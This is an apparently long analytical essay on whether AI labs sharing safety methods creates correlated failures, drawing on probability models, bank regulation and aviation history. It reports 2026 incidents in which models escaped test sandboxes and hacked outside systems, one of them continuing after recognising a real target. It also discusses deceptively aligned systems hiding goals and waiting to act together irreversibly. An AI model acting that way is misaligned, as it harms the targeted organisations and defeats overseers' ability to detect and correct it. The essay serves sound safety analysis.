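# Shared AI safety practices and the risk of correlated failure across developers

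## What labs share, and what it means for failures to be correlated

AI safety practices are the methods, tests and rules that companies use to prevent harm from their AI models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These labs compete, but they face much the same safety problems. They could all adopt one well-tested safety method, or each could use its own. The shared method will probably fail less often at any one lab, but if testing missed a flaw in it, every lab will have that flaw. Airlines that fly one type of aircraft and farmers who plant one variety of a crop face a similar trade-off.

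### Four kinds of safety practice

Training methods shape how a model behaves. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, so that a lab can decide whether it is safe to train the model further or release it. Operating procedures govern the company's conduct, such as how it guards a model's files against theft and who it tells after an incident. Formal standards are written rules that apply across companies. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three labs are preparing an industry body, which would probably write such rules.

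The four kinds overlap, and similarity in one tends to bring similarity in another. Twelve companies have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will handle the most severe risks of its models. Every policy in the 2024 edition of the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, for instance in helping someone develop a biological weapon. A threshold is part of a company's procedures, but the company needs an evaluation to find out whether a model has crossed it, so labs with similar thresholds will tend to look for similar dangers. Informal habits can also become rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards,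 although the institute does not seek to impose requirements itself.

### Independent and correlated failures

Five neighbouring houses each have one smoke alarm. The alarms fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change how likely you think the others are to have failed. If they do, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, any given pair will both fail in about one year out of a hundred. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than that. This can happen simply because one builder fitted all five alarms in the same month, so they wear out at around the same time.

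Common-mode failure is narrower. It means that several units fail at once from one shared cause. If the five alarms run off the mains and have no batteries, a power cut silences them all. A shared blind spot is a defect that every user of a practice has and that the practice does not reveal. If all five alarms are a model that responds quickly to flames but hardly at all to a smouldering sofa, the monthly test won't reveal the problem, because the test button checks only the horn and the battery. People notice a power cut, but they can live with the blind spot for years while the alarms pass every test.

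*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines a "failure mode" as a condition under which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One failure mode it gives for RLHF is that a model's work becomes too advanced for people to judge. Raters who cannot tell whether an answer is true cannot steer the model towards true answers. Every lab that relies on human ratings has this weakness, and the ratings will not reveal it, because a false answer that convinces the raters gets a high score.

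Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques protecting one system, each with a 10% chance of failing, where harm follows only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Applying the example to labs requires a further assumption about how many labs have to fail before catastrophe follows, because a safe model at one lab does not ordinarily protect the public from an unsafe model at another.

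Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta train their own models, but in 2026 they had a small common-mode failure involving a shared supplier, Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for several labs. During its tests, models from all three labs reached the open internet and broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The labs pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes a spokesperson describing Meta's case as the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular acknowledged it had "unintentionally" given models internet access.

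The breaches happened at different times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its cases to April, and the company found them only in late July. Its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false, and running the evaluations did not reveal it, so the case involves a blind spot as well as a shared cause.

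The shared cause did not always lead to the same behaviour in the three models involved in Anthropic's incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after its written reasoning had identified the target as a real system. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken into one company's application. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, they illustrate how a second safeguard, here the model's own training, can limit the harm from a fault that many tests share.

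### Sharing a method and sharing news of a failure

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day when it saw signs of a problem. By July 24 it had identified all three incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The organisations it was able to reach had not noticed the incidents.

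The news about OpenAI's models gave Anthropic something to look for in its own records, although OpenAI had not given it a training method or a test. It was useful even though the two cases differed technically. OpenAI's models got out of their environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, while Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open. Sharing information about failures differs from sharing a method, because a lab that adopts a competitor's method also takes on its defects. A lab that hears about a competitor's failure can check for the same weakness and repair it in its own way.

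In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six companies that have piloted it. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern" such as skill at developing weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The brief separates this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority after an event that meets some threshold. The distinction matters for correlated failures because other labs get no warning from a report sent only to a regulator unless the regulator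 passes it on. The brief also suggests keeping the two separate because companies will tell each other less if anything they share might trigger a legal duty to report.

The line between information and method is not always clear. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and "enhanced safety protocols", among other things, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A protocol is a method. A collection of jailbreaks is information about failures, but the agreement allows recipients to use shared information to build evaluations and to generate training data that closes known gaps. If six labs train and test their models against the same collection, all six may be vulnerable to an attack it doesn't include. Labs can keep most of the benefit of sharing by telling one another what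 went wrong and each developing its own fix, though this takes more work than copying an existing one.

Labs can also have a weakness in common without having shared anything. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was taken aback by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took to detect the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring. That gap could arise without any agreement between the labs, because companies that hurry to do the same work can neglect the same routine tasks.

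### Models, methods and judges

When people say that labs are becoming alike, they may mean that the labs' models are alike, that their safety methods are alike, or that the same people and tests judge their results. A lab can differ from its competitors in one of these respects while matching them in the others.

Labs that use different safety methods can still have correlated failures if their models are similar, because some weaknesses arise before any safety method is applied. Dung and Mai discuss emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a language model to behave badly in many unrelated areas. They cite research that traces it to internal representations of "evil" characters, which the model picks up in pretraining, the early stage in which it learns to predict text. If two labs pretrain on similar text, both of their models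 might end up with such representations, whatever the labs do afterwards.

Safety methods with different names can be similar. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) resembles RLHF, except that another AI model, working from a written set of principles, replaces or supplements the human raters. Dung and Mai consider seven general failure modes and judge that five apply to both methods, including dangerous generalisation from training to new situations and a model pretending to have the intended goals. Two labs could therefore truthfully claim to use different methods and still be exposed to many of the same failures. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it gives a reason to count labs' methods as diverse, when assessing correlated failures, only if they differ in principle and not just in detail.

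Failures can also be correlated because labs share evaluations. If five labs train quite different models by different methods but use the same evaluation to decide what to release, any danger the evaluation misses can get through at all five. The Irregular case was a cruder version of this problem. The fault was in the testing environment, so it reached all three labs despite the differences between their models.

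### The two strategies

The case for sharing practices starts from a shortage of people who can design a good safety method or recognise a bad one. Labs that work separately spread those people thin. With a common method, a defect that appears at one lab can lead to a repair at all five. Careless labs benefit from the work of careful ones, which matters a great deal if disaster is most likely to come from the worst lab. Outside inspectors know what to check. Competition also becomes less of an obstacle, because safety methods often impose a "safety tax", a loss of performance, money or time, and a lab has less to fear from accepting that loss when its competitors accept it too.

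One reason for labs to use different safety methods is that nobody can list all the conditions under which present methods fail, and testers mostly find the problems they think to look for. If the methods differ in principle, an unforeseen condition is less likely to make them all fail. A disagreement between two methods may be the first sign that either has a problem. Variety also keeps alternatives available. Dung and Mai recommend holding some methods in reserve in case models develop a tendency, such as resistance to shutdown, that the usual training cannot handle. A method that some lab already uses makes a better reserve than one that exists only in papers. Dung and Mai would often direct research towards a technique that fails more often than its rivals, as long as it fails under different conditions.

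Both cases have some merit, and which is stronger depends on three questions. One is how much sharing lowers the per-lab failure probability, meaning the chance that a given lab has a catastrophic safety failure over some stated period. Good numbers are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its first year of exchanges led to concrete improvements across its members, but it is an industry body describing its own programme, and it gives no figures.

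Sharing practices adds less correlation than it appears to if the labs' failures would have been correlated anyway, because their models are alike or they hire the same testers. In that case, a lab that insists on its own method may give up the benefits of a common one and gain little independence.

The effect of correlation depends on how many labs must fail for catastrophe to follow. If one is enough (the any-failure condition), correlation does no harm by itself. For a given failure probability at each lab, failures that happen together leave more periods in which no lab fails. If catastrophe requires every lab to fail (the all-failure condition), correlation removes the protection of having several labs, as in the example of the ten techniques. Which condition applies probably depends on the danger. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen has to get past only one lab's safeguards.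 A model that spreads through computer networks might meet defenders equipped with other labs' models, and the outcome would then depend largely on whether those models have the same fault.

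## When a lower failure rate outweighs a shared blind spot

A simple probability model quantifies the trade-off for n labs over a fixed period, such as a decade. With probability c, a shared cause makes all n labs fail together. If no shared cause occurs, each lab still fails independently with probability q. Labs that adopt a common practice hope to lower q, but they also raise c.

For no lab to fail, the period must pass without a shared cause, which has probability 1 − c, and each of the n labs must then avoid a failure of its own, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The product is the chance that nothing goes wrong anywhere. Subtracting it from 1 gives

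P(at least one lab fails) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

There are two ways for every lab to fail. The shared cause may strike, or it may not strike and all n labs may happen to fail separately, so

P(every lab fails) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The chance of catastrophe is the probability that at least one lab fails under the any-failure condition, or that every lab fails under the all-failure condition. With several labs and a small q, qⁿ is tiny, so the chance that every lab fails is almost exactly c. Better testing at each lab can't reduce this chance below c unless it also finds the shared defect.

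### Five labs, two strategies

Suppose five labs each use a different method, with q at 10% and no shared cause of failure. Now suppose they all adopt one method, which cuts q to 2% but brings a 4% chance (c) of a failure that hits everyone. The last column of the table shows how high c could rise, with q still at 2%, before the shared method did as badly as the five different ones.

| Failures needed for catastrophe | Five different methods | One shared method | Break-even value of c |
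|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 13.2% | 35% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| At least three | 0.86% | 4.0% | 0.85% |
| All five | 0.001% | 4.0% | 0.001% |

Sharing is much safer if one failure is enough, and still safer if it takes two. It is riskier if three labs must fail, and about 4,000 times riskier if all five must. The figures for the shared method barely change below the second row because nearly all of its multiple failures come from the shared cause. Without that cause, the chance that two or more of the sharing labs fail is under 0.4%.

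The 35% in the top row is so high because, under the any-failure condition, five simultaneous failures are no worse than one. If a shared method had a 35% chance of failing everywhere, each lab would have a 36% chance of failure, compared with 10% for a lab using its own method, yet the chance that at least one lab fails would be the same. Someone who finds that result absurd probably doesn't fully accept the any-failure condition.

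The break-even point also depends on how much sharing helps and on how many labs there are. If the common method cut q only from 10% to 8%, the five labs could tolerate a c of about 10% under the any-failure condition. If it didn't cut q at all, any increase in c would only add risk. With the original figures, three labs could tolerate a c of about 23% and ten labs about 57%, since each additional lab with its own method adds another chance of failure.

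These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements to replace them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models a race among three companies, also uses scenario figures. Most come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month period of very fast AI progress carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. In the paper's milder case, the same measures lower the chance from 25% to 10%. The paper describes all of these figures as scenario inputs, not estimates.

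Even a reliable estimate of the total risk is not enough to choose a policy. If three companies have a 75% chance of at least one catastrophic failure between them, they might fail independently, with a 37% chance each, or they might share a single defect that has a 75% chance of causing all three to fail. The two cases call for different policies.

Expert opinion doesn't supply a reliable total either. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe among 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers to the same question varied much less, with a mean of 10.2% and a middle range from 3.5% to 15.8%. That agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because if the 241 models learned from much the same text, their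 answers are far from independent.

### Correlation at a fixed failure rate

In the worked example, sharing both lowers each lab's risk and makes the labs more likely to fail together. Holding each lab's total chance of failure at 10% while varying c isolates the second effect. With c at zero, the chance that at least one of five labs fails is 41%. That chance drops to 27.5% if half of each lab's risk comes from a shared cause (c at 5%), and to 10% if all of it does, because the labs then either all fail or all survive.

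The average number of failures is the same in each case, half a failure per period, but correlation bunches failures into fewer periods, so more periods have none. In general, if p is a given lab's total chance of failure, then 1 − p equals (1 − c)(1 − q), and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ/(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹. For a fixed p, this chance falls as c rises, but the chance that all five labs fail rises from 0.001% to 5% and then 10%.

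Some writers on AI risk conclude from this that the world is lucky that labs build AI in much the same way. The leading labs all use deep learning. They mostly train transformers, a type of neural network, to predict text from the internet, and they sell the results to the public as chatbots. Suppose that any given way of building AI has a 10% chance of being lethally dangerous. If four labs all use the same method, the world faces a 10% risk, but if they use four different methods, the risk rises to 34%, because a single dangerous design would be enough. The similarity also helps safety researchers who study the inner workings of transformers, since their job would be far harder if every lab used a different kind of network.

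The argument implies that secrecy between labs is a hazard, because it lets their designs drift apart. It also implies that a lab that trails its rivals but uses unusual methods may add more risk than a leader whose methods everyone else shares, since another lab would probably have built the leader's design anyway.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is the any-failure condition, under which one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If everyone uses the same design and it is dangerous, there are no safe systems to fall back on. That makes no difference under the any-failure condition, but it would matter a great deal if safe systems could contain a dangerous one. The second assumption is that an unusual design is as likely to be dangerous as the common one, but a developer might depart from the common design precisely to make a safer system.

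Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers that possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He gives two reasons to doubt the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people do. First, AI companies share training and alignment techniques that "may fail in a correlated way", and the cost of training may mean that all systems derive from a handful of base models. c may therefore be high, so the all-failure condition would give less protection than one would expect from the number of labs. Second, a small fraction of misaligned systems might exploit technologies that favour attackers, so that good systems could not always stop them. If so, the any-failure condition is more accurate, and making the labs more independent would not restore the protection.

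### When the first system decides the rest

Alignment researchers have debated since 2020 what it would mean for advanced AI systems to be nearly all alike. The case for expecting this is mainly economic. Training an advanced system costs vastly more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job, and most other organisations will buy or license it. A government that insists on its own system will probably use a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will use each system to help build the next, which is likely to inherit its strengths and faults. Smaller and more reckless developers will eventually build advanced systems too, but by then those systems will be weak compared with the leaders'.

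If this is right, systems will be aligned to about the same degree, so either nearly all of them will pursue what people intended or nearly none will. Similar systems might cooperate more easily, which would reduce the danger of destructive conflict between them. But almost everything would depend on the first advanced system. Developers could not count on releasing it, watching for faults and doing better next time, because later systems would have the same faults.

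In the five-lab example, if the labs use different methods, a failure at one leaves each of the others with a 10% chance of failing. If they share a method, a failure at one raises the chance for each of the others to 68%, because the shared cause is probably to blame. If one of the labs sharing a method gets through the whole period safely, the shared cause did not occur, and each of the others has only a 2% chance of failing. A safe record partway through the period is less reassuring, because the system may still have a blind spot that nothing has triggered yet.

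One critic objects that two systems can use the same algorithm but be fine-tuned, or trained further for particular work, on different data. If alignment depends on fine-tuning, similar algorithms don't guarantee similar alignment. The reply is that fine-tuning matters less once a system is general enough to do all the tasks people want. Fine-tuning it for one task then mostly specifies which task it should do, and is unlikely to change whether it is really trying to do what people ask. The critic also expected systems to end up about equally well aligned, but for the more hopeful reason that people will put in the effort to make all of them safe.

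Developers' reports conflict on how similar separately trained models will be. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2024) had noticed that, given the same data and enough training, almost any sufficiently large model "converges to the same point", whatever its architecture. If so, labs with similar data will get similar models even if their methods look different. But others at OpenAI have said that repeating a training run with only the random starting conditions changed can produce a noticeably different personality. The three Anthropic models involved in the 2026 breaches also behaved differently from one another. None of this was a controlled test of alignment, but it suggests that models can have similar abilities and still act differently under pressure.

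The sharpest disagreement is about whether systems with similar hidden goals would give any warning. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training while hiding other goals. If its developers are likely to replace it with a system that has different goals, it may act early and clumsily, which would alert people to the danger. If all the systems have similar hidden goals, replacement does little to threaten those goals, so the systems can wait until they can act together irreversibly. Critics answered that this assumes a sudden jump in ability. They argued that long before a system can deceive people perfectly, somebody will catch one trying, perhaps by tricking a company's boss out of money.

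Defenders of the argument replied that no jump is necessary, because the argument depends on the order in which systems gain abilities. Systems that learn to conceal their aims and judge their chances before they can seize control may never make a failed attempt. Similarly, a crew planning a mutiny keeps quiet until it is strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has been growing steadily for months.

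Part of this dispute was about what counts as a warning. Some participants included a deceptive model caught in the laboratory, while others counted only real harm from a model in use. Both sides accepted that similarity between systems does little to stop researchers from finding problems in the laboratory, but they disagreed about whether such findings would make governments and companies much more careful. The breaches of 2026 support the critics, at least where faults are not deliberately hidden, because one lab's disclosure was enough to make another search its records.

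Small failures may also help people prepare for larger ones. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile, because they prevent a danger so completely that, if they ever fail, people face it at full strength without having built defences against weaker versions. He thinks, for example, that the spread of AI models is easier to cope with if weak models spread first. The other participant in the discussion questioned whether defenders would fare as well against attackers as this seems to assume. A shared method fits Narayanan's description if it removes most small failures and leaves a rare large one. The formulas omit this effect because they treat one period in isolation and don't account for what labs learn from minor accidents.

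### Layers inside a lab and labs side by side

The case for correlation between labs does not apply to the safeguards inside a single lab. Those safeguards are layered, like the ten techniques that Dung and Mai imagine, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Because the all-failure condition holds by design within a lab, correlation between its safeguards is harmful whichever condition holds between labs.

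Suppose five labs each train their model to refuse dangerous requests and run a separate monitor over its answers. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, and a lab fails only if both do. If all the labs use the same two safeguards, and a safeguard that fails at one lab fails at all of them, the chance that at least one lab fails is 1%, and so is the chance that all five do. If each lab instead builds its own equally good pair, and the pairs fail independently, the chance of at least one failure rises to 4.9%, while the chance that all five fail drops to one in ten billion. So if one lab's failure is enough for catastrophe, the labs do best by sharing one set of safeguards that differ from one another. If catastrophe requires every lab to fail, it also helps if the sets differ from lab to lab.

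Amodei's essay is consistent with this. He worries about techniques that fail together across the industry, and he wants developers to seek safety "in several different, independent ways", including by examining a model's inner workings to check its training. He also warns that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

For some purposes, though, separate labs do act as layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. A flaw at any of them could spread quickly to every application built on its models. But most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, ready to take over immediately, so their service stops only if both providers fail.

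If the figures from the five-lab example described service outages, a developer with one provider would be better off if the labs shared a method, because its risk of an outage would fall from 10% to about 6%. A developer with a backup provider would be worse off, because its risk of losing both would rise from 1% to 4%.

### The regulator's dilemma

Each calculation so far has assumed no catastrophe below a threshold and a full catastrophe above it, but many kinds of harm grow with the number of failures. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand, Battey and colleagues, 2011) models such a case in banking. Each bank divides its money among several classes of asset and fails if its total losses pass a limit. A bank concerned only with its own safety spreads its money across all the classes, so that no single loss can ruin it. But if every bank does this, they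 all hold nearly the same assets, and a year bad enough to ruin one will ruin the others.

The paper sets the cost to society of k bank failures at kˢ, where s is at least 1. When s equals 1, two failures cost twice as much as one, and the regulator should want what each bank wants, since the total cost depends only on how often each bank fails. When s equals 2, two failures cost four times as much as one, and five cost 25 times as much. As s rises, it becomes better for the banks to hold different mixtures of assets, even though each bank is then somewhat more likely to fail. The regulator then faces a dilemma, because making the system safer means making individual banks less safe. Beale and his co-authors found that the banks' exposure to risk and the differences between their holdings largely explain the expected cost in their model. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for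 diversifying in different ways.

Applied to the five labs, the same cost function gives the shared method a lower expected cost than five different methods when s is 1 (0.30 against 0.50), but a higher one when s is 2 (1.10 against 0.70). The two strategies break even when s is about 1.56, where five simultaneous failures are about twelve times as bad as one. Given these inputs, a regulator who thinks five simultaneous failures would be worse than that should prefer the different methods.

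An insurer is in much the same position as the bank regulator, because it can absorb scattered claims but not a large number at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* separates three sources of simultaneous claims: the failure of one company on which many customers depend, an outside event that raises losses for many customers, and interactions among AI agents. The outside event need not be technical. A single court ruling that extended developers' liability could raise the losses of many otherwise unconnected policyholders, and a different training method would not protect against it.

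The comparison between labs and banks fails in a few places. A bank's collapse is costly, but economies survive it, so it makes sense to accept more single failures in exchange for fewer joint ones. If one lab's failure could be catastrophic for everyone, later failures would add no further harm. That corresponds to an exponent of zero, which is outside the range Beale and his co-authors considered and reverses their advice. The regulator would then want each lab to be as safe as possible, even if that meant any failure would affect all of them at once.

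Shared risk is also much easier to measure in banks. A bank can list its assets, and a regulator can compare the lists and look up how the same assets behaved in past crises. A lab can list its safety methods, but the list doesn't reveal which of them have a defect in common, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate c. Holding different assets probably reduces the risk that two banks share, but two labs that use different methods may wrongly believe they have reduced theirs.

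## Aviation's gains from common standards and its fleet-wide failures

Airlines, unlike AI labs, have a long record of past catastrophes to learn from. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents involving commercial jets since 1959. Over the same decades, manufacturers, airlines and governments came to share design rules, cockpit procedures, accident findings and, more recently, data on near misses. Flying became much safer, and aviation is the best-documented case for sharing safety practices. The industry has also had defects that affected whole fleets.

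### The fall in fatal accidents

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The rate for scheduled flights was 0.11 in 2025, down from 0.27 a year earlier, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 over the same year because a single crash killed 260 people. MIT News reports that passengers' risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

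Accident figures for a single year depend heavily on what one counts. ICAO found four fatal accidents in 2025, while the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found eight, partly because it includes unscheduled flights. Boeing leaves out the year's deadliest crash, Air India flight 171, because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Averages over several years are steadier. IATA's five-year average fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

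### How the sharing works

Before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer must show a government authority that the design meets common certification rules. Under American and European rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Authorities in other countries largely rely on the first authority's certification, so a good rule protects passengers almost everywhere.

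The effect of certification is hard to measure because no airliners fly without it. The nearest comparison is between airlines that have been through IATA's common audit of how they operate and airlines that have not. Audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the others. This gap probably overstates the effect of the audit, since the two groups differ in other ways. Turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets, and African airlines had about six times the world average. An airline that can afford to prepare for an audit may also have newer aircraft and use better airports.

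Standard procedures and training help crews avoid mistakes and catch the ones they make. A captain can fly a sound aircraft into the ground if nobody else in the cockpit speaks up. Crew resource management teaches captains to invite correction and junior pilots to offer it. It emerged in the 1970s and became standard in the 1980s, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Standard phrases and checklists also let two pilots who have never met work together safely. But shared habits can also be unsafe. Around Reagan National Airport, near Washington, controllers and helicopter crews came to rely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there at night, killing 67 people.

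Investigators then have to explain such accidents to everyone else. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, gives this duty to the country where the accident happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations about the Washington collision. Its report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) addresses 33 of the recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. Many countries do less. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. In Africa, the figure was only 19%.

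The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the US government and the industry formed in 1997, turned such reports into common remedies. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the process in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's first team studied ten well-documented reports from several countries on crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground. It reconstructed the sequence of events in each crash and proposed 106 remedies. A second team checked whether these were affordable and practical, and reduced them to eight projects. Airlines adopted CAST's remedies voluntarily.

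An airworthiness directive, by contrast, is an order that a regulator can issue when it finds an unsafe condition in a design. It can require every owner of that type to inspect their aircraft, alter them or stop flying them by a given date. Authorities abroad usually do the same. The repair can therefore reach thousands of aircraft that have never had a problem. Accident statistics don't isolate the effect of directives, but the cases below show what a directive can do.

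The newest mechanism, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), is used to find hazards before they cause accidents. It began in October 2007 with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. It combines flight recordings, pilots' reports and government data. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the airlines' data without identifying details, so that an airline can report a mistake without exposing itself. In 2014, CAST adopted its first remedies based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident prompting them. They dealt with aircraft that strayed from their planned departure routes.

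ASIAS did not prevent the Washington collision. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Another FAA system showed helicopters and airplanes passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to those measurements but did not actively monitor them, and the Army did not take part in ASIAS. Controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but their superiors did not act, and nobody with the authority to close the route put the evidence together.

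### How much credit sharing deserves

The fatality risk on U.S. airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) attributes the fall jointly to CAST, new aircraft, regulations and other activities. ASIAS can account for almost none of it, since it started near the end of the period. The improvement in the 1960s came before crew resource management was standard.

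CAST estimated that its work had cut risk by 73% by 2007. Its analysts weighted past accidents by severity, then judged how far each project would reduce the risk of each one. This is a reasonable way to choose between projects, but the result is an informed estimate by people who worked on the programme, and it doesn't show how many crashes would have happened without the programme.

Better aircraft account for some of the gain. Of the four generations into which Airbus sorts jets, the third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has computers that can stop a pilot from exceeding safe limits. Over the past ten years the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Both fly under broadly the same international rules, so common standards don't readily explain the gap. Airbus has an interest in this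 comparison, as its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Safer airlines may also be more likely to buy newer jets, which could explain part of the gap.

Still, new designs cannot fully explain the improvement. The fatal accident rate for the entire fleet was 0.39 in 2005, much higher than the rate for third-generation jets now. Some of the difference may reflect the retirement of even older types, and one year is a small sample, but training, procedures and repairs to existing aircraft probably helped too.

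The effects of technology and sharing are also hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. Terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who fly too close to the ground, spread across the industry because regulators required them. Airlines' pooled data later showed that pilots were learning to disregard the warnings because of false alarms. CAST adopted changes, and reports of false alarms fell, according to the FAA. Sharing probably deserves substantial credit for spreading improvements and correcting them, but there is no sound basis for expressing that credit as a percentage.

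### Three fleet-wide failures

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when the nose appeared too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a false reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the entire fleet of nearly 400 aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required new pilot training.

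Regulators abroad had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. A weakness in the FAA's review therefore became a weakness almost everywhere. Regulators also learned less from the first crash than they could have. The FAA issued a directive telling pilots how to handle the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the defect could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it.

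Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, causing the autopilot to disconnect. The crew raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled and fell. It had three probes in case one failed, but all three were the same model, so the same ice could block them all. Other A330s and A340s had already lost their airspeed readings for short periods. About 200 aircraft in the two families had probes from the same manufacturer. Within about three months, European regulators had banned the model involved and ordered airlines to fit a rival manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. Later training changes addressed stalls and manual flying at high altitude.

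In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height, and several people on board needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November it announced that about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, more than half of the A320 family in service, and European regulators issued an emergency directive. Most needed only a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. Nobody had died by 1 December, when Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to repair.

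### Why the industry survived them

Each of these defects was present in many aircraft, but a local event, such as a bad sensor or a patch of ice, had to trigger it. The accidents came one at a time, not all at once as the probability model in the previous section assumed, so regulators had a chance to intervene. The two 737 MAX crashes were a little over four months apart. At that rate, 20 more months of flying without a repair would have led to four or five more crashes, although two events are a poor basis for a forecast.

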